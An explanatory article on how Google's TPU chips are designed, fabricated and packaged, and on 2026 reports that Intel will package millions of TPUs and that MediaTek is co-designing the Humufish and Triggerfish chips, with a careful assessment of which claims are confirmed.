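# Google's reported use of Intel packaging and MediaTek design for future TPUs

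## How is an AI chip such as a TPU made?

A Tensor Processing Unit, or TPU, is a chip that Google designs for training and running AI models. Most of a neural network's computing time goes to multiplying large grids of numbers, and the main part of a TPU is a block of circuits that does little else. According to Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units*, the block contains thousands of small arithmetic units, and data passes from one to the next without returning to memory at every step. Google uses TPUs for Gemini, its family of AI models, and for Search, Photos and Maps.

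In June 2026, journalists and analysts reported that Google had booked Intel, the American chipmaker, to package more than three million TPUs in 2028, and that it was developing a future TPU with MediaTek, a Taiwanese chip designer. Packaging is a late stage in making a chip, and the company that does it need not be the one that made the silicon.

Google could buy all its AI chips from Nvidia, the market leader, and already uses some of Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs), but those have to suit many customers and many kinds of program. In *Our eighth generation TPUs*, Vahdat, Google's chief technologist for AI infrastructure, argues that planning the chip, the network, the software and the AI models together can get far more work out of each watt. The article announces a product, so it may overstate the gain. Efficiency still matters, because electricity, as well as the supply of chips,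 now limits what a data centre can do.

Google also rents TPUs to its cloud customers and has recently begun supplying them to customers' own data centres. Ghoshal (2026), in *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises*, reported that the first arrived in the second quarter of 2026, though Google keeps most TPUs for its own use or for rental. Deutscher (2026), in *Oracle brings Google's TPUs to its cloud, adds ChatGPT integrations*, reported in October that Oracle is also bringing TPUs to its cloud.

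Ironwood, the seventh-generation TPU, is a good example to follow through manufacturing because Google has published a fair amount about it. Google has since announced four eighth-generation chips, the last two in November 2026 (Dotson, 2026, *Google advances agentic AI custom silicon expanding TPU family*), but Ironwood is the newest TPU it lists as generally available.

### Design and tape-out

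A chip starts as a list of requirements, such as how much arithmetic it should do per second and how much memory it needs. Architects turn the list into a plan of the main blocks and the routes data will take between them. Other engineers write out the logic in detail and then use specialised software to produce the physical design, which fixes where the transistors and wires will sit. They license some blocks ready-made from other firms. In *How AI Chips Are Made*, Grunewald and Phenicie describe a loop of simulating, checking and revising that lasts a year or longer for a leading AI chip.

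Google shares this work with a design partner, a company that supplies part of the chip's design and manages its production. Broadcom, an American company that works on AI chips for all the big cloud firms, has reportedly held that role for most TPUs. MediaTek, best known for phone processors, reportedly leads on one of the eighth-generation chips, according to heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators*. None of the three companies owns a factory that could make a TPU, which is normal in this business. Design needs little machinery but accounts for about half of the value added in the semiconductor supply chain, according to an estimate in the OECD's *Understanding the semiconductor value chain*.

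The design phase ends with tape-out, when the designers send the finished files to the factory. By then the design fits only one company's manufacturing process, because the engineers have worked to that factory's rules and data. Moving to a rival's factory means redoing much of the physical design. This dependence also makes lead times long, so Google has to guess years ahead what its models will need, and an order for 2028 can be reported in 2026.

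### Wafer fabrication, and why big chips come in pieces

Wafer fabrication means making the circuits on a wafer, a thin disc of very pure silicon, typically 300 millimetres across. The factory coats the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, shines ultraviolet light on it through a patterned mask, and etches away material where the pattern allows. It then adds another layer and repeats the process. The factory builds the transistors first and then the metal wiring on top of them, which takes hundreds of steps. Intel's *How Silicon Die Become Chip Packages* reports that fabrication takes several weeks.

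A foundry is a company that fabricates wafers to other companies' designs. According to the research group Epoch AI, the foundry TSMC (Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company) fabricates nearly all leading-edge AI chips, including TPUs.

Each wafer carries many copies of the same rectangular circuit, which a saw cuts apart into pieces called dies. Testers sort the working dies from the faulty ones, often before the wafer is cut. The foundry may do this itself or leave it to a specialist in assembly and test. The share of dies that work is called the yield. A higher yield makes each working die cheaper, because a wafer costs the same to process however many of its dies work.

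The reticle limit is one reason designers can't simply draw a bigger die when they want a faster chip. A lithography machine prints the wafer one patch at a time, and the largest patch it can print in a single exposure is 26 by 33 millimetres, or 858 square millimetres.

The other is yield, which falls as dies grow. One speck of dust can ruin a die, and a large die is a larger target. If defects land at random, with an average of D per square centimetre, then the share of dies of area A that escape them all is e^(−AD). Take D as 0.1, which is a round number for illustration and no factory's actual figure. A die of 800 square millimetres then comes out clean about 45% of the time, and a die half that size about 67% of the time. A 300-millimetre wafer has room for roughly 65 of the large dies, so about 29 good ones. It has room for about 143 of the small dies, of which 96 or so work, and that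 is enough for 48 chips with two dies each. (Some of the gain comes from the wafer's round edge, where small rectangles fit better.)

The rest of the gain depends on testing the dies before joining them. If two untested halves were joined, both would work only 45% of the time (67% of 67%), the same as the single large die.

The formula is a simplification, because a defect does not always ruin a die. *Ironwood* (Jouppi and Lakshmanamurthy, 2025), a presentation by two Google engineers, lists "logic repair to improve yield" among the chip's features. It also describes Ironwood as the first TPU with two compute dies, the dies that do the arithmetic. ServeTheHome's *Google Ironwood TPU Swings for Reasoning Model Leadership at Hot Chips 2025* says Google split the compute die to get around the reticle limit. The Next Platform's *With “Ironwood” TPU, Google Pushes The AI Accelerator To The Floor*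 estimates from a photograph that the two dies together are slightly larger than the limit, which fits that explanation. Google Cloud's documentation, *TPU7x (Ironwood)*, mentions cheaper and more efficient manufacturing.

Splitting a chip has drawbacks. Each Ironwood die has its own half of the memory, and software has to treat the chip as two devices. The two dies also need a very fast link between them, which the package has to provide.

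### Packaging and memory

A bare die is fragile, and its contacts are far too small to solder to a circuit board. Packaging solves both problems. In ordinary packaging, a machine attaches the die to a substrate, which is a layered board usually made of organic material. Wiring in the substrate connects the die's contacts to larger, more widely spaced ones that fit the circuit board. A cover then protects the die.

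Advanced packaging joins several dies and stacks of memory so closely that they work as one chip. The wires in an ordinary substrate are too coarse for this, so the packager adds silicon with finer wiring. In the best-known form of TSMC's CoWoS, this silicon is a layer beneath all the dies. Intel's EMIB instead uses small silicon bridges only where dies meet.

The memory is HBM (high-bandwidth memory), which consists of memory dies stacked on top of one another. The South Korean memory company SK hynix makes it, as do Samsung and Micron. An Ironwood package holds eight stacks, four on each side of the compute dies, for a total of 192 gibibytes.

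HBM sits beside the compute dies because an AI chip spends much of its time waiting for data. The chip has to read a language model's parameters from memory repeatedly as it generates an answer. According to Google Cloud's documentation, Ironwood can do about 4,600 trillion low-precision operations a second and read about 7.4 trillion bytes a second from HBM. That is more than 600 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte, so memory can be the bottleneck even with HBM so close. The host computer's ordinary memory can't replace HBM because the link to it carries only about 64 billion bytes a second in each direction, roughly a hundredth as much.

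HBM gets its speed from its large number of wires. Each stack of the type in Ironwood has 1,024 data wires, so eight stacks have 8,192, and each wire carries only about 7 gigabits a second. The links between Ironwood chips use far fewer wires and run at 112 gigabits a second per channel. Thousands of wires will not fit across an ordinary circuit board, so HBM's wires have to be very fine, and signals in very fine wires weaken quickly with distance. Longer wires would each need a stronger circuit to drive them, and several thousand of these circuits would use a lot of power and take up room on the die. The stacks are therefore placed within millimetres of the compute die, inside the same package. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) also states that conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections for a modern AI chip.

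Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 high-bandwidth memory (HBM) made up about two-thirds of the component cost of AI chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. A packaging fault can therefore cost far more than the packaging work itself, because it can ruin good compute dies and eight good stacks of memory.

Once the parts are in place, the packager fills the gaps with epoxy and fits a metal lid to carry away heat. The chip then goes through "burn-in", a period at high voltage and temperature that is meant to make weak chips fail early. After that it undergoes electrical tests, followed in Intel's factories by a simulation of how the customer will use it. Specialist assembly-and-test companies do this work for much of the industry, though TSMC and Intel have their own packaging plants.

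The finished chips go to a server assembler, usually a contract electronics manufacturer. Four Ironwood chips share a liquid-cooled tray, and the trays go into racks along with ordinary processors. Google links up to 9,216 of the chips into a single system.

### Two purchases

Fabricating an AI chip's compute dies and packaging them with memory are separate services. TSMC has done both for most AI chips so far, so it has been reasonable to say, as people often do, that TSMC "makes" Google's or Nvidia's chips. *The Semiconductor Ecosystem* (Blank, 2022) lists foundries and outsourced assembly-and-test firms as separate industry segments, alongside integrated manufacturers, which design and make their own chips. Intel is an integrated manufacturer, but it also sells fabrication and packaging to other companies, and a customer can buy one without the other.

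Chip fabrication and packaging don't physically have to happen in the same place. Grunewald and Phenicie note that finished wafers typically travel to a different facility for packaging. Neither TSMC nor Intel makes HBM, so whichever of them packages an AI chip is already assembling another company's parts.

The two services can also run short at different times. Epoch AI estimates that the four big American designers used only about 11% of the world's leading-edge wafer capacity in 2024 and 2025. Around the end of 2024, they were taking nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS packaging output. A designer could therefore have enough dies but too little packaging capacity to turn them into finished chips.

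Engineers lay out a die's contacts to suit a particular packaging method, so Google has to choose its packager well before production, and a late change requires more design work. Google can still have TSMC fabricate the compute dies and send them to Intel for packaging. The dispute over the reported Intel order depends on this distinction between fabrication and packaging, because Intel could package millions of TPUs without fabricating any of their compute dies.

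## What was reported in June 2026, and what have the companies confirmed?

Reports that Google wanted Intel to package a TPU go back at least to November 2025. TrendForce's *AI Boom Drives Demand for Ultra-Large Packaging* (2025), a release from a Taiwanese market-research firm, described some cloud companies as weighing a move from TSMC's CoWoS to Intel's EMIB. Google planned to use EMIB in a TPU due in 2027, TrendForce wrote, and Meta was considering it for its own AI chips. Mujtaba, in *Google Is Reportedly A Major Intel Foundry Customer*, passed on a similar report about a chip called TPU v8e. (The press seems to use both "v8e" and "v9" for the same chip.)

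In April 2026 WIRED reported that Intel was in talks with at least two large customers for its packaging, Google and Amazon. WIRED cited "multiple sources", according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel reportedly in talks with Google and Amazon over advanced packaging*. Intel's chief financial officer, David Zinsner, had told an investors' conference in March that the company was close to signing packaging deals worth billions of dollars a year. TechSpot understood the deals to be with big cloud companies.

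Google and Intel announced a different deal on 9 April. Google committed to future generations of Intel's Xeon processors, the general-purpose chips in many servers, and agreed to customise Intel's infrastructure processing units, which handle networking, storage and security. The companies disclosed no purchase commitments, according to Bloomberg's *Intel Wins Google Promise to Keep Using Xeon in Data Centers* (2026). All of these are Intel's own products, so the announcement does not confirm a TPU order.

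By May, at least one analyst was treating Intel's role as settled and asking how many chips it could produce. Ming-Chi Kuo, who covers Asian electronics suppliers for TF International Securities, argued in *Ming-Chi Kuo on Intel's EMIB-T packaging for Google TPU v8e (Humufish)* (2026) that output of the TPU code-named Humufish would depend on the supply of substrates and on EMIB-T, a newer form of EMIB that carries power straight up through the silicon bridges. He also wrote that TSMC would like MediaTek to place the wafer orders for the main compute die, so he was already assuming before the June reports that TSMC would fabricate it.

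MediaTek was more guarded. Vince Hu, a senior vice president, told reporters in Taipei on 29 May that the company supports both CoWoS and EMIB. "We let our customers choose," he said (Reuters, *As Advanced Packaging Tech Takes Center Stage So Does Taiwan's MediaTek*, 2026). According to a report soon afterwards, MediaTek told a Goldman Sachs investor event that its next programme would use only EMIB-T. MediaTek denied this, according to an update to Zafar's *MediaTek Says Intel & TSMC Are Crucial Partners For Packaging*, and said that it worked closely with TSMC and had added Intel to its list of suppliers.

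### The order for three million TPUs

On 8 June The Information, a technology news site, reported that Intel would "manufacture more than three million Tensor Processing Units in 2028", as quoted in The Verge's *Google is reportedly turning to Intel to make its AI chips*. The Information cited four unnamed people with direct knowledge of the talks. According to The Next Web's *Google orders chips from Intel and Nvidia is testing its tech*, Google had placed a firm order after months of testing Intel's packaging.

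Nvidia had not ordered anything, but it was exploring whether Intel could join four graphics dies into one processor, and it was running small trial batches on 18A, Intel's most advanced manufacturing process. SK hynix was testing whether its HBM worked reliably with Intel's packaging.

The Information's headline, "Google and Nvidia Consider Intel as Backup Chip Manufacturer", was milder than its text. "Consider" had to cover both an order and an evaluation, so the headline is weak evidence that Google was still undecided. It is less clear how binding the order is. Reuters' *Alphabet taps Intel to make three million in-house chips, The Information reports* (2026), a summary from the same day, doesn't give the price, the terms or the chip's name. Intel declined to comment to Reuters, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, did not immediately respond. Reuters could not verify the report.

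Much of the later coverage relies on that one article, even where it seems to have other sources. For instance, Quartz (2026) credits Bloomberg with the detail about months of testing, but The Information had already reported it, so Bloomberg may well have been repeating that report.

The date also changed as outlets retold the story. *Intel Shares Surge 11% Following Report of Google TPU Order* (Yu, 2026) says Intel will produce the chips "by 2028", while *Intel Foundry Gains Momentum as Google Reportedly Orders 3M TPUs* (TrendForce, 2026) says "through 2028". The difference matters because packaging three million chips in one year takes far more capacity than packaging them over two or three. The Verge and Reuters both say "in 2028" and are the safer guides to what The Information wrote.

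### Manufacture or package?

The word "manufacture" started an argument because earlier reports had pointed only to packaging, as Zafar observed in *Intel’s Rumored 3 Million TPU Win For Google Gets Cold Water*, and Intel now seemed to be making the chips as well. TrendForce's news summary of 9 June called the deal a "foundry order". A day later the Taiwanese press was covering the disagreement itself, with TechNews' *是晶圓代工，還是先進封裝* (2026) presenting it in the headline as a question of whether the order is for foundry work or advanced packaging.

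The investment bank JPMorgan took the second view, calling the report "a storm in a teacup" with "nothing clearly new" in it. Its analysts allowed that Google might well be considering Intel as a backup manufacturer, but they saw little evidence for it. They wrote that "these chips are still being fabbed at TSMC", using its 2-nanometre process for the compute die and its 3-nanometre process for the I/O die, which moves data on and off the chip.

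Citi, another bank, was less sure. It told clients that most professional investors took the report to be about packaging. But Laura Chen, who covers Taiwanese chip companies for Citi, thought the order could include Intel's foundry and design services as well as EMIB-T.

Chen's reading has some merit because it takes The Information's verb literally and fits the shortage that supposedly drove Google to Intel. TSMC's most advanced wafer lines are full, as are its packaging lines, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reportedly books Intel for packaging more than 3 million TPUs*. If Intel only packages the chips, Google still has to wait for TSMC to make the dies, which gives it a motive to have Intel make the dies too.

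A motive doesn't show that Google ordered fabrication, however, and the details point to packaging. Google spent months testing Intel's packaging. The Next Web describes trial wafers on 18A for Nvidia, which had ordered nothing, but mentions none for Google, which had supposedly ordered millions of chips. Google would probably have run such trials before committing to fabrication on that scale, and the four well-informed people would probably have mentioned them.

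The timetable also suggests that TSMC, rather than Intel, would fabricate the compute die, since a die for Intel's factories would have needed its own physical design, begun well before 2028. Kuo had assumed in May that TSMC would fabricate it, and JPMorgan agrees and names the processes. Google could in principle have two versions of the same chip, one for each foundry, at extra cost, but none of these reports mentions a second version.

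JPMorgan faulted The Information for thin evidence, but Zafar's summary includes no evidence from the bank for its own flat statement about TSMC. Analysts of this kind often rely on conversations with suppliers. Outsiders can check neither those conversations nor The Information's four sources. Still, the packaging reading is much more likely, because Kuo and JPMorgan agree and Chen suggested only that fabrication might be included.

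It also explains how careful people could have written "manufacture". The packager produces the finished chips, so someone at Google or Intel could naturally speak of Intel "making" three million TPUs. Tom's Hardware used "packaging" in its 10 June headline but "build" for Intel's role in the article's first sentence.

### Intel's shares

Intel's shares rose at once. Newsquawk's *Google (GOOGL) and Nvidia (NVDA) are reportedly looking at Intel (INTC)*, a bulletin for traders, recorded an initial jump of 14.1%. Rooprai (2026), in *Lip-Bu Tan's Intel Eyed to Make Three Million Custom AI Chips*, reported for Reuters that the shares were up more than 13% before the market opened, and a later version of the Reuters story had them up more than 9% in early trading. That evening, TheStreet (2026) put the rise at roughly 13%, while Yu's figure is 11%. The figures differ at least partly because the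 reporters checked the share price at different times.

The order does not account for all of the rise. Chip shares were recovering from a sell-off the previous Friday, though Intel's rose more than the rest. Intel's shares had also gained nearly 169% since January, so investors were already receptive to good news about the company.

The jump in Intel's shares doesn't show that investors expected it to fabricate TPUs. If Citi was right, most professional investors had packaging in mind. TSMC's shares are slightly better evidence. They were up nearly 3% before the news and still up 1.8% just after it, a small drop if investors believed TSMC was losing the manufacture of three million AI chips. But a few minutes of trading on a volatile day can't settle the question.

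Packaging alone would bring Intel substantial revenue. The research firm Bernstein estimates that EMIB costs a few hundred dollars per chip, but cautions that no outside customer has yet used it in production. At an illustrative $300 each, three million chips would bring in about $900 million. Intel's foundry division earned $174 million from outside customers in the first quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Fabricating the dies as well would bring in more money and give Intel a major customer for advanced chipmaking, where it still trails TSMC.

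### The Triggerfish reports

Two weeks later, on 22 June, Kuo wrote on X that Google was developing an upgraded version of Humufish and had again chosen MediaTek as its only development partner, according to Asianet Newsable's summary of the post. Kuo expected Google to buy one to two million of the new chips over their lifetime, on top of four to five million Humufish, with production starting in late 2027 and growing in 2028. Each would cost about 30% more than a Humufish, according to a Chinese summary by the news site 36Kr, which PulseAugur's *Google upgrades TPU v9 chip, Alibaba releases HappyHorse 1.1* reproduces.

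36Kr reported Kuo as saying that the code name was "possibly" Triggerfish. Asianet Newsable and most later reports left out the "possibly".

The research outlet FundaAI published its own report on Triggerfish on 23 June. According to Mujtaba's *Google Taps MediaTek to Build TPUv9 “Triggerfish”*, it said the chip would have a general-purpose processor (CPU) in the same package as the compute die. FundaAI expected Humufish to enter production in the third quarter of 2027 and Triggerfish in the fourth. The same day, according to TrendForce's *MediaTek Seen Raising Prices 10–20%, Reportedly Wins TPU v9 Orders* (2026), the Taiwanese newspaper Commercial Times reported, citing people in the supply chain, that MediaTek had won major orders for the ninth-generation TPU.

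The three reports came out within two days, but they may not be independent, because analysts and trade reporters in this field talk to many of the same suppliers and read each other's work. FundaAI did add details that are missing from the summaries of Kuo's post, which suggests it had at least some information of its own.

Asianet Newsable's account of Kuo's post does not mention Intel. The June reports on Triggerfish are not evidence that Intel will package it, although it is reasonable to guess that an upgraded Humufish would use EMIB-T, which Kuo linked to Humufish in May.

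The Information's figure of more than three million Humufish in 2028 is plausible if Google takes four to five million in all, beginning in late 2027, as Kuo estimated. That doesn't show that the order exists. Kuo was estimating shipments over the chip's whole life, and according to 36Kr he left his estimate unchanged in June. Before The Information's report, an article on index.vn, a much weaker source, had put Humufish at 3.5 million units by the end of 2028. JPMorgan may have had such earlier estimates in mind when it found nothing clearly new.

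### What the companies have said

In July, Intel spoke of a growing backlog of unfilled orders for EMIB-T but didn't name the customers. Its policy is to let customers announce their own products, according to index.vn, so we can infer little from its silence about Google.

An article on the industry forum SemiWiki treats a remark by Zinsner as an indirect forecast of TPU volumes. He had said that Intel used to expect packaging to bring in hundreds of millions of dollars a year and now saw demand in the billions. According to the article, the industry widely understands that Intel will have only one sizable outside packaging customer over the next two to three years, Google's ninth-generation TPU. That assumption is shaky, because WIRED had named Amazon alongside Google in April, and Microsoft had also come forward by November.

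MediaTek has made the firmest statement so far. On 31 July its chief executive, Rick Tsai, confirmed on an earnings call that the company was using EMIB-T in its custom AI chip programme. Taiwan's Economic Daily News, cited in TrendForce's *MediaTek Advances 400G SerDes on 2nm, Targeting Google TPU v10* (2026), reported that this was the first time MediaTek had said so. In May the company had said only that customers could choose EMIB. On 15 July, Shilov's *Intel's EMIB packaging gains traction* (2026) still described Google's choice of EMIB-T for Humufish as "reported".

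According to the Taipei Times (2026), Tsai said that MediaTek's first custom AI chip, for "a US cloud service provider", would enter volume production in the fourth quarter of 2026. A second would follow, in early 2028 according to the Economic Daily News. Tsai does not seem to have named Google, but TrendForce writes that the two chips are "widely believed" to be Google's eighth- and ninth-generation TPUs.

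That belief has good grounds. Eight days before the call, the brokerage KGI told clients that MediaTek's main custom AI projects were two Google chips. KGI's *2Q26 results preview* (2026) puts the start of Zebrafish, an eighth-generation TPU, in the fourth quarter of 2026 and the start of Humufish a year later. Tsai gave the same date for the first chip and a slightly later one for the second. It is hard to think of another American cloud company that would fit.

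The accounts of the call are less clear about which of the two chips uses EMIB-T. MediaTek said that its AI projects use both CoWoS and EMIB-T, according to a Commercial Times report that TrendForce relayed in September. The natural guess is that Zebrafish uses CoWoS and Humufish uses EMIB-T, which matches what Kuo wrote in May.

Even if that guess is right, Tsai confirmed less than some headlines suggest. TrendForce put his remark under the heading "Intel Packaging Deal Confirmed", but he confirmed only a technology and a supplier. In these accounts, he doesn't give the number of chips, say that Google has placed an order with Intel, or specify which company would pay Intel. Later in August, Liu (2026) wrote in *Google, MediaTek embrace advanced packaging diversification* that Google's TPU "was confirmed to adopt" EMIB. The phrase doesn't identify who confirmed this, but it was most likely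 Tsai.

Microsoft gave a plainer confirmation on 18 November, when it publicly committed to using EMIB. That commitment makes Intel's packaging business more credible, but it is not evidence about Google's order. If anything, it makes Intel's general remarks about demand harder to read as hints about TPUs, because Intel now has another large customer it could be referring to.

As of early December 2026, neither Google nor Intel appears to have confirmed the order or its size. Neither appears to have denied it.

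| Claim | First source | Kind of source | Confirmed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google plans to use EMIB in a TPU due in 2027 | TrendForce, November 2025 (earliest found) | Market-research firm | MediaTek in part: it uses EMIB-T for custom AI chips, customer not named |
| Intel is in packaging talks with Google and Amazon | WIRED, April 2026 | Unnamed sources | Nobody |
| Google has ordered more than three million TPUs from Intel for 2028 | The Information, 8 June 2026 | Four unnamed people | Nobody; Intel declined to comment |
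| TSMC will still fabricate the dies | Kuo's posts, May 2026 (implied); JPMorgan, June 2026 (stated) | Analysts | Nobody |
| The order may include fabrication by Intel | Laura Chen of Citi, June 2026 | Analyst's opinion | Nobody |
| Google is developing Triggerfish with MediaTek | Kuo, 22 June 2026 | Analyst's supply-chain research | Nobody |
| Triggerfish has a CPU in the package | FundaAI, 23 June 2026 | Research outlet | Nobody |
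| Intel's backlog for EMIB-T is growing | Intel, July 2026 | Company statement | Intel, without naming Google |
| Microsoft will use EMIB | Microsoft, 18 November 2026 | Company statement | Microsoft |

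## Which TPU would Intel package, and what is Triggerfish?

Analysts expect Intel to package a TPU code-named Humufish, which Google is developing with MediaTek. Triggerfish is an upgraded version of Humufish that Google has reportedly also ordered from MediaTek. The two are easy to confuse because articles about Triggerfish tend to mention the Intel order too. TweakTown's *Google taps MediaTek to build its next Triggerfish TPU chip* and Mujtaba's article on the FundaAI report both do this, but they connect Intel's packaging only with Humufish. As of early December 2026, Google does not appear to have announced either chip.

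### Generations and code names

Google announced its eighth generation of TPUs in April 2026 as two chips. TPU 8t is for training, in which a model learns from data, and TPU 8i is for inference, in which a finished model answers requests. TSMC fabricates both on its 3-nanometre process, according to Tom's Hardware's *Inside Google's TPU V8 strategy, delivering two chips for two crucial tasks*. The 8t has 216 gigabytes of HBM3E high-bandwidth memory, and the 8i has 288. Mujtaba reports that TSMC also packages both chips, using CoWoS.

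In November Google added two systems that use the 8i and 8t silicon. TPU 8i Max puts two 8i chips in one package, for models that work through very long documents or histories. TPU 8tx combines the 8t's silicon with AMD host processors and, as Dotson explains, hardware that isolates a customer's sensitive data. Tom's Hardware's *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security* listed all four systems as "coming soon".

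Vahdat (2026), in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*, counts four new TPU systems in one year. Lin (2026) had reported the faster schedule in September, in *Google outlines AI compute expansion, speeds TPU cycle to 6 months*. At that pace, an upgraded Humufish soon after the original would not be surprising. However, Triggerfish would need at least one new die, while the November systems reuse existing dies.

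Sources disagree about which eighth-generation TPU, the 8t or the 8i, is Sunfish and which is Zebrafish. They mostly agree that MediaTek worked on Zebrafish and Broadcom on Sunfish. Wccftech's *Google Splits TPUv8 Strategy Into Two Chips* identifies Zebrafish as the 8i, and Tom's Hardware also credits MediaTek with the 8i. But Counterpoint Research's *MediaTek to Contribute 1 in 4 AI ASIC Server Compute Shipments* (2026) identifies Zebrafish as the 8t, and Kuo linked MediaTek to the 8t in May. Mujtaba, who writes for Wccftech, has published both versions.

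A twelve-layer stack of HBM3E normally holds 36 gigabytes, so the 8t's memory capacity implies six stacks and the 8i's implies eight. The published bandwidths are consistent with this, at about 1.1 terabytes a second per stack for both chips. BestHub's *Why Google’s Split 8th‑Gen TPU Could Out‑Earn General‑Purpose GPUs* gives Zebrafish six stacks, which would make it the 8t. But the same article labels Zebrafish as the 8i and gives the wrong manufacturing process for both chips, so it is poor evidence. Zebrafish seems slightly more likely to be the 8t. Intel's reported order is unaffected either way, because both chips reportedly use CoWoS.

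Reports have labeled Humufish both v8e and v9. In December 2025, TechNode's *MediaTek reportedly secures major orders for two generations of Google TPUs* (2025) called MediaTek's first TPU v7e and the expected follow-on v8e. By April, FundaAI's newsletter *Deep|AI Infra 2026* (FUNDA, 2026) was calling them v8x (Zebrafish) and v8e (Humufish). By June, Kuo and FundaAI were both using v9 for Humufish. Outsiders probably moved Humufish to the ninth generation because Google launched MediaTek's first chip as part of the eighth. Mujtaba describes Humufish as "formerly v8e", which supports this.

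Humufish would probably be in the same generation as a Broadcom chip. Mujtaba relayed a report that Broadcom would design a TPU v8p, also due in the fourth quarter of 2027, and that TSMC would package it.

Plans for the tenth generation are much less certain. According to TrendForce's *MediaTek Advances 400G SerDes on 2nm* (2026), GF Securities analyst Jeff Pu considers a MediaTek platform called Icefish the only officially confirmed v10 project, but TrendForce doesn't say who confirmed it. Tom's Hardware's *Google reportedly taps AMD to design next-generation TPU* raised the possibility of an AMD-designed chip with general-purpose processor cores in the package. DIGITIMES's *Google TPU戰線展開 聯發科、超微、博通或許「並不互斥」* (2026) placed that rumour in the v10 generation and noted that neither company had elaborated. A week later, *Google's TPU v10 turns multi-vendor, deepening MediaTek's ASIC role* (Liu,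 2026) described v10 as having several suppliers.

EconoTimes' *Google’s TPU v10t Roadmap Points to a 512GB HBM5 Design in 2028* (2026) describes the most detailed tenth-generation plan, an unverified roadmap for a TPU v10t that would use TSMC's A14 process and Intel's EMIB-T packaging. This plan would give Intel a role beyond one generation, but the roadmap deserves little weight because EconoTimes doesn't identify its origin.

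In the table, everything below the four eighth-generation systems is a report or an estimate.

| Chip | Design partner | Packaging | Memory | Timing | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPU 8t | Broadcom or MediaTek (sources disagree) | TSMC CoWoS (reported) | 216 GB HBM3E | Announced April 2026 | Google; Tom's Hardware; Mujtaba |
| TPU 8i | MediaTek or Broadcom (sources disagree) | TSMC CoWoS (reported) | 288 GB HBM3E | Announced April 2026 | Google; Tom's Hardware; Mujtaba |
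| TPU 8tx | Same silicon as 8t | Not stated | Not stated | Announced November 2026 | Google; Tom's Hardware |
| TPU 8i Max | Two 8i chips | Not stated | Twice the 8i's bandwidth | Announced November 2026 | Google; Tom's Hardware |
| Humufish (v8e or v9) | MediaTek | Intel EMIB-T | HBM4 or HBM4E (sources disagree) | Between Q3 2027 and early 2028 | Kuo; FUNDA; Mujtaba |
| TPU v8p | Broadcom | TSMC CoWoS and SoIC (die stacking) | Not reported | Q4 2027 | Mujtaba |
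| Triggerfish (v9) | MediaTek | Not reported | HBM4E | Late 2027, before later reports of delay | Kuo; FundaAI, via Mujtaba |
| Icefish (v10) | MediaTek | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Jeff Pu, via TrendForce |
| TPU v10t | Google, possibly with MediaTek | Intel EMIB-T | 512 GB HBM5 | Q4 2028 | Unverified roadmap, via EconoTimes |
| Unnamed v10 chip | AMD | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Rumour, via DIGITIMES |

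### The case for Humufish

Rumours circulated in Taiwan in April that Google had moved Humufish to CoWoS. FUNDA thought this highly unlikely, partly because of the chip's size. It described a package with four compute dies, four I/O dies and twelve stacks of memory, with a total area 9.5 times the reticle limit. That is about 8,150 square millimetres, or a square 90 millimetres on a side. FUNDA argued that only EMIB-T could currently handle a package that large.

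FUNDA also wrote that Google had prepaid Intel to secure capacity. If true, that would be a much firmer commitment than testing or talks, and it would predate The Information's report by about two months. Neither company appears to have confirmed it. FUNDA attributed the rumours to people confusing Humufish with a backup design at MediaTek that used CoWoS.

Counterpoint was more cautious later that month. It said MediaTek was proposing EMIB-T, which was still going through qualification, the tests a technology must pass before production. It also left open whether Humufish would use only EMIB-T. In May, Kuo wrote that TSMC still wanted the packaging work but seemed unlikely to get it, as Google intended. By July, Shilov was describing a reported choice of EMIB-T over CoWoS-L, the version of CoWoS that uses small silicon bridges.

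The reports therefore point fairly consistently to Humufish, and MediaTek's confirmation in July that it uses EMIB-T is consistent with this. It is less clear which chip the order for three million TPUs is for, because Reuters' summary of The Information's report doesn't name it. Humufish is the obvious candidate, because it is the only TPU that these analysts both link to Intel and expect in large numbers in 2028.

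### What Triggerfish would add

The fullest account of Kuo's June post is 凤凰网科技's *郭明錤：谷歌深化与联发科合作，开发升级版TPU押注AI智能体* (2026), a Chinese news summary. Kuo expected three main changes from Humufish: two to three times as much SRAM, a new die, and HBM4E memory instead of HBM4. He linked them to AI agents and reinforcement learning.

An AI agent is a program that uses a model to work towards a goal over many steps. A coding agent's model might read a bug report and write a fix. Ordinary software then runs the tests, and the model reads the results and tries again. A TPU is suited to running the model, while the tests run on a CPU, normally in the host server. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many such tasks, and training adjusts it towards the attempts that scored well.

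Either part of this loop can delay the other. Kuo expected Triggerfish to ease both the "CPU wall" and the "memory wall", according to The Tech Outlook's *Google TPU v9 Triggerfish With MediaTek Tipped*. That would mean the system spends less time waiting for ordinary processing or for data.

#### The CPU die

Kuo called the new die a "simulation die", while FundaAI described a CPU tile in the same package as the compute die. These are probably the same part, since both Kuo and FundaAI said it would handle switching between training and inference, although TweakTown lists them separately. Kuo thought it might also manage the TPU locally, but he expected it to be used mainly for reinforcement learning and coordinating agents. "Simulation" may refer to the simulated environments in which models practise tasks, but that is a guess.

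A CPU beside the compute die could shorten the handover between the model and ordinary code, but the benefit would depend on the task. If an agent's tests take a minute to run, saving a fraction of a second on the handover makes no practical difference. A simulated game that needs a decision every few milliseconds could benefit more, because handovers take up a larger share of the total time.

A small die also can't replace a server full of processors and memory. Large jobs, such as compiling a big program, would presumably stay on the host or on other machines. The reports don't give the number of CPU cores, so it is hard to tell how much work could move into the package.

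#### More SRAM

SRAM is fast memory on the chip itself. While generating an answer, a model repeatedly reads its parameters and the key-value cache, a stored record of the text so far. Kuo argued that more SRAM would keep more of this data on the TPU, which would reduce data movement and speed up answers where delay matters most.

Google gives a similar explanation for the SRAM in an existing chip, the 8i. The chip has 384 megabytes, three times as much as Ironwood, and Vahdat writes that Google chose the amount to suit the key-value caches of reasoning models. The 8i's HBM is 750 times larger, but a large model runs across many chips at once, and a full group of 1,024 8i chips has about 390 gigabytes of SRAM in total.

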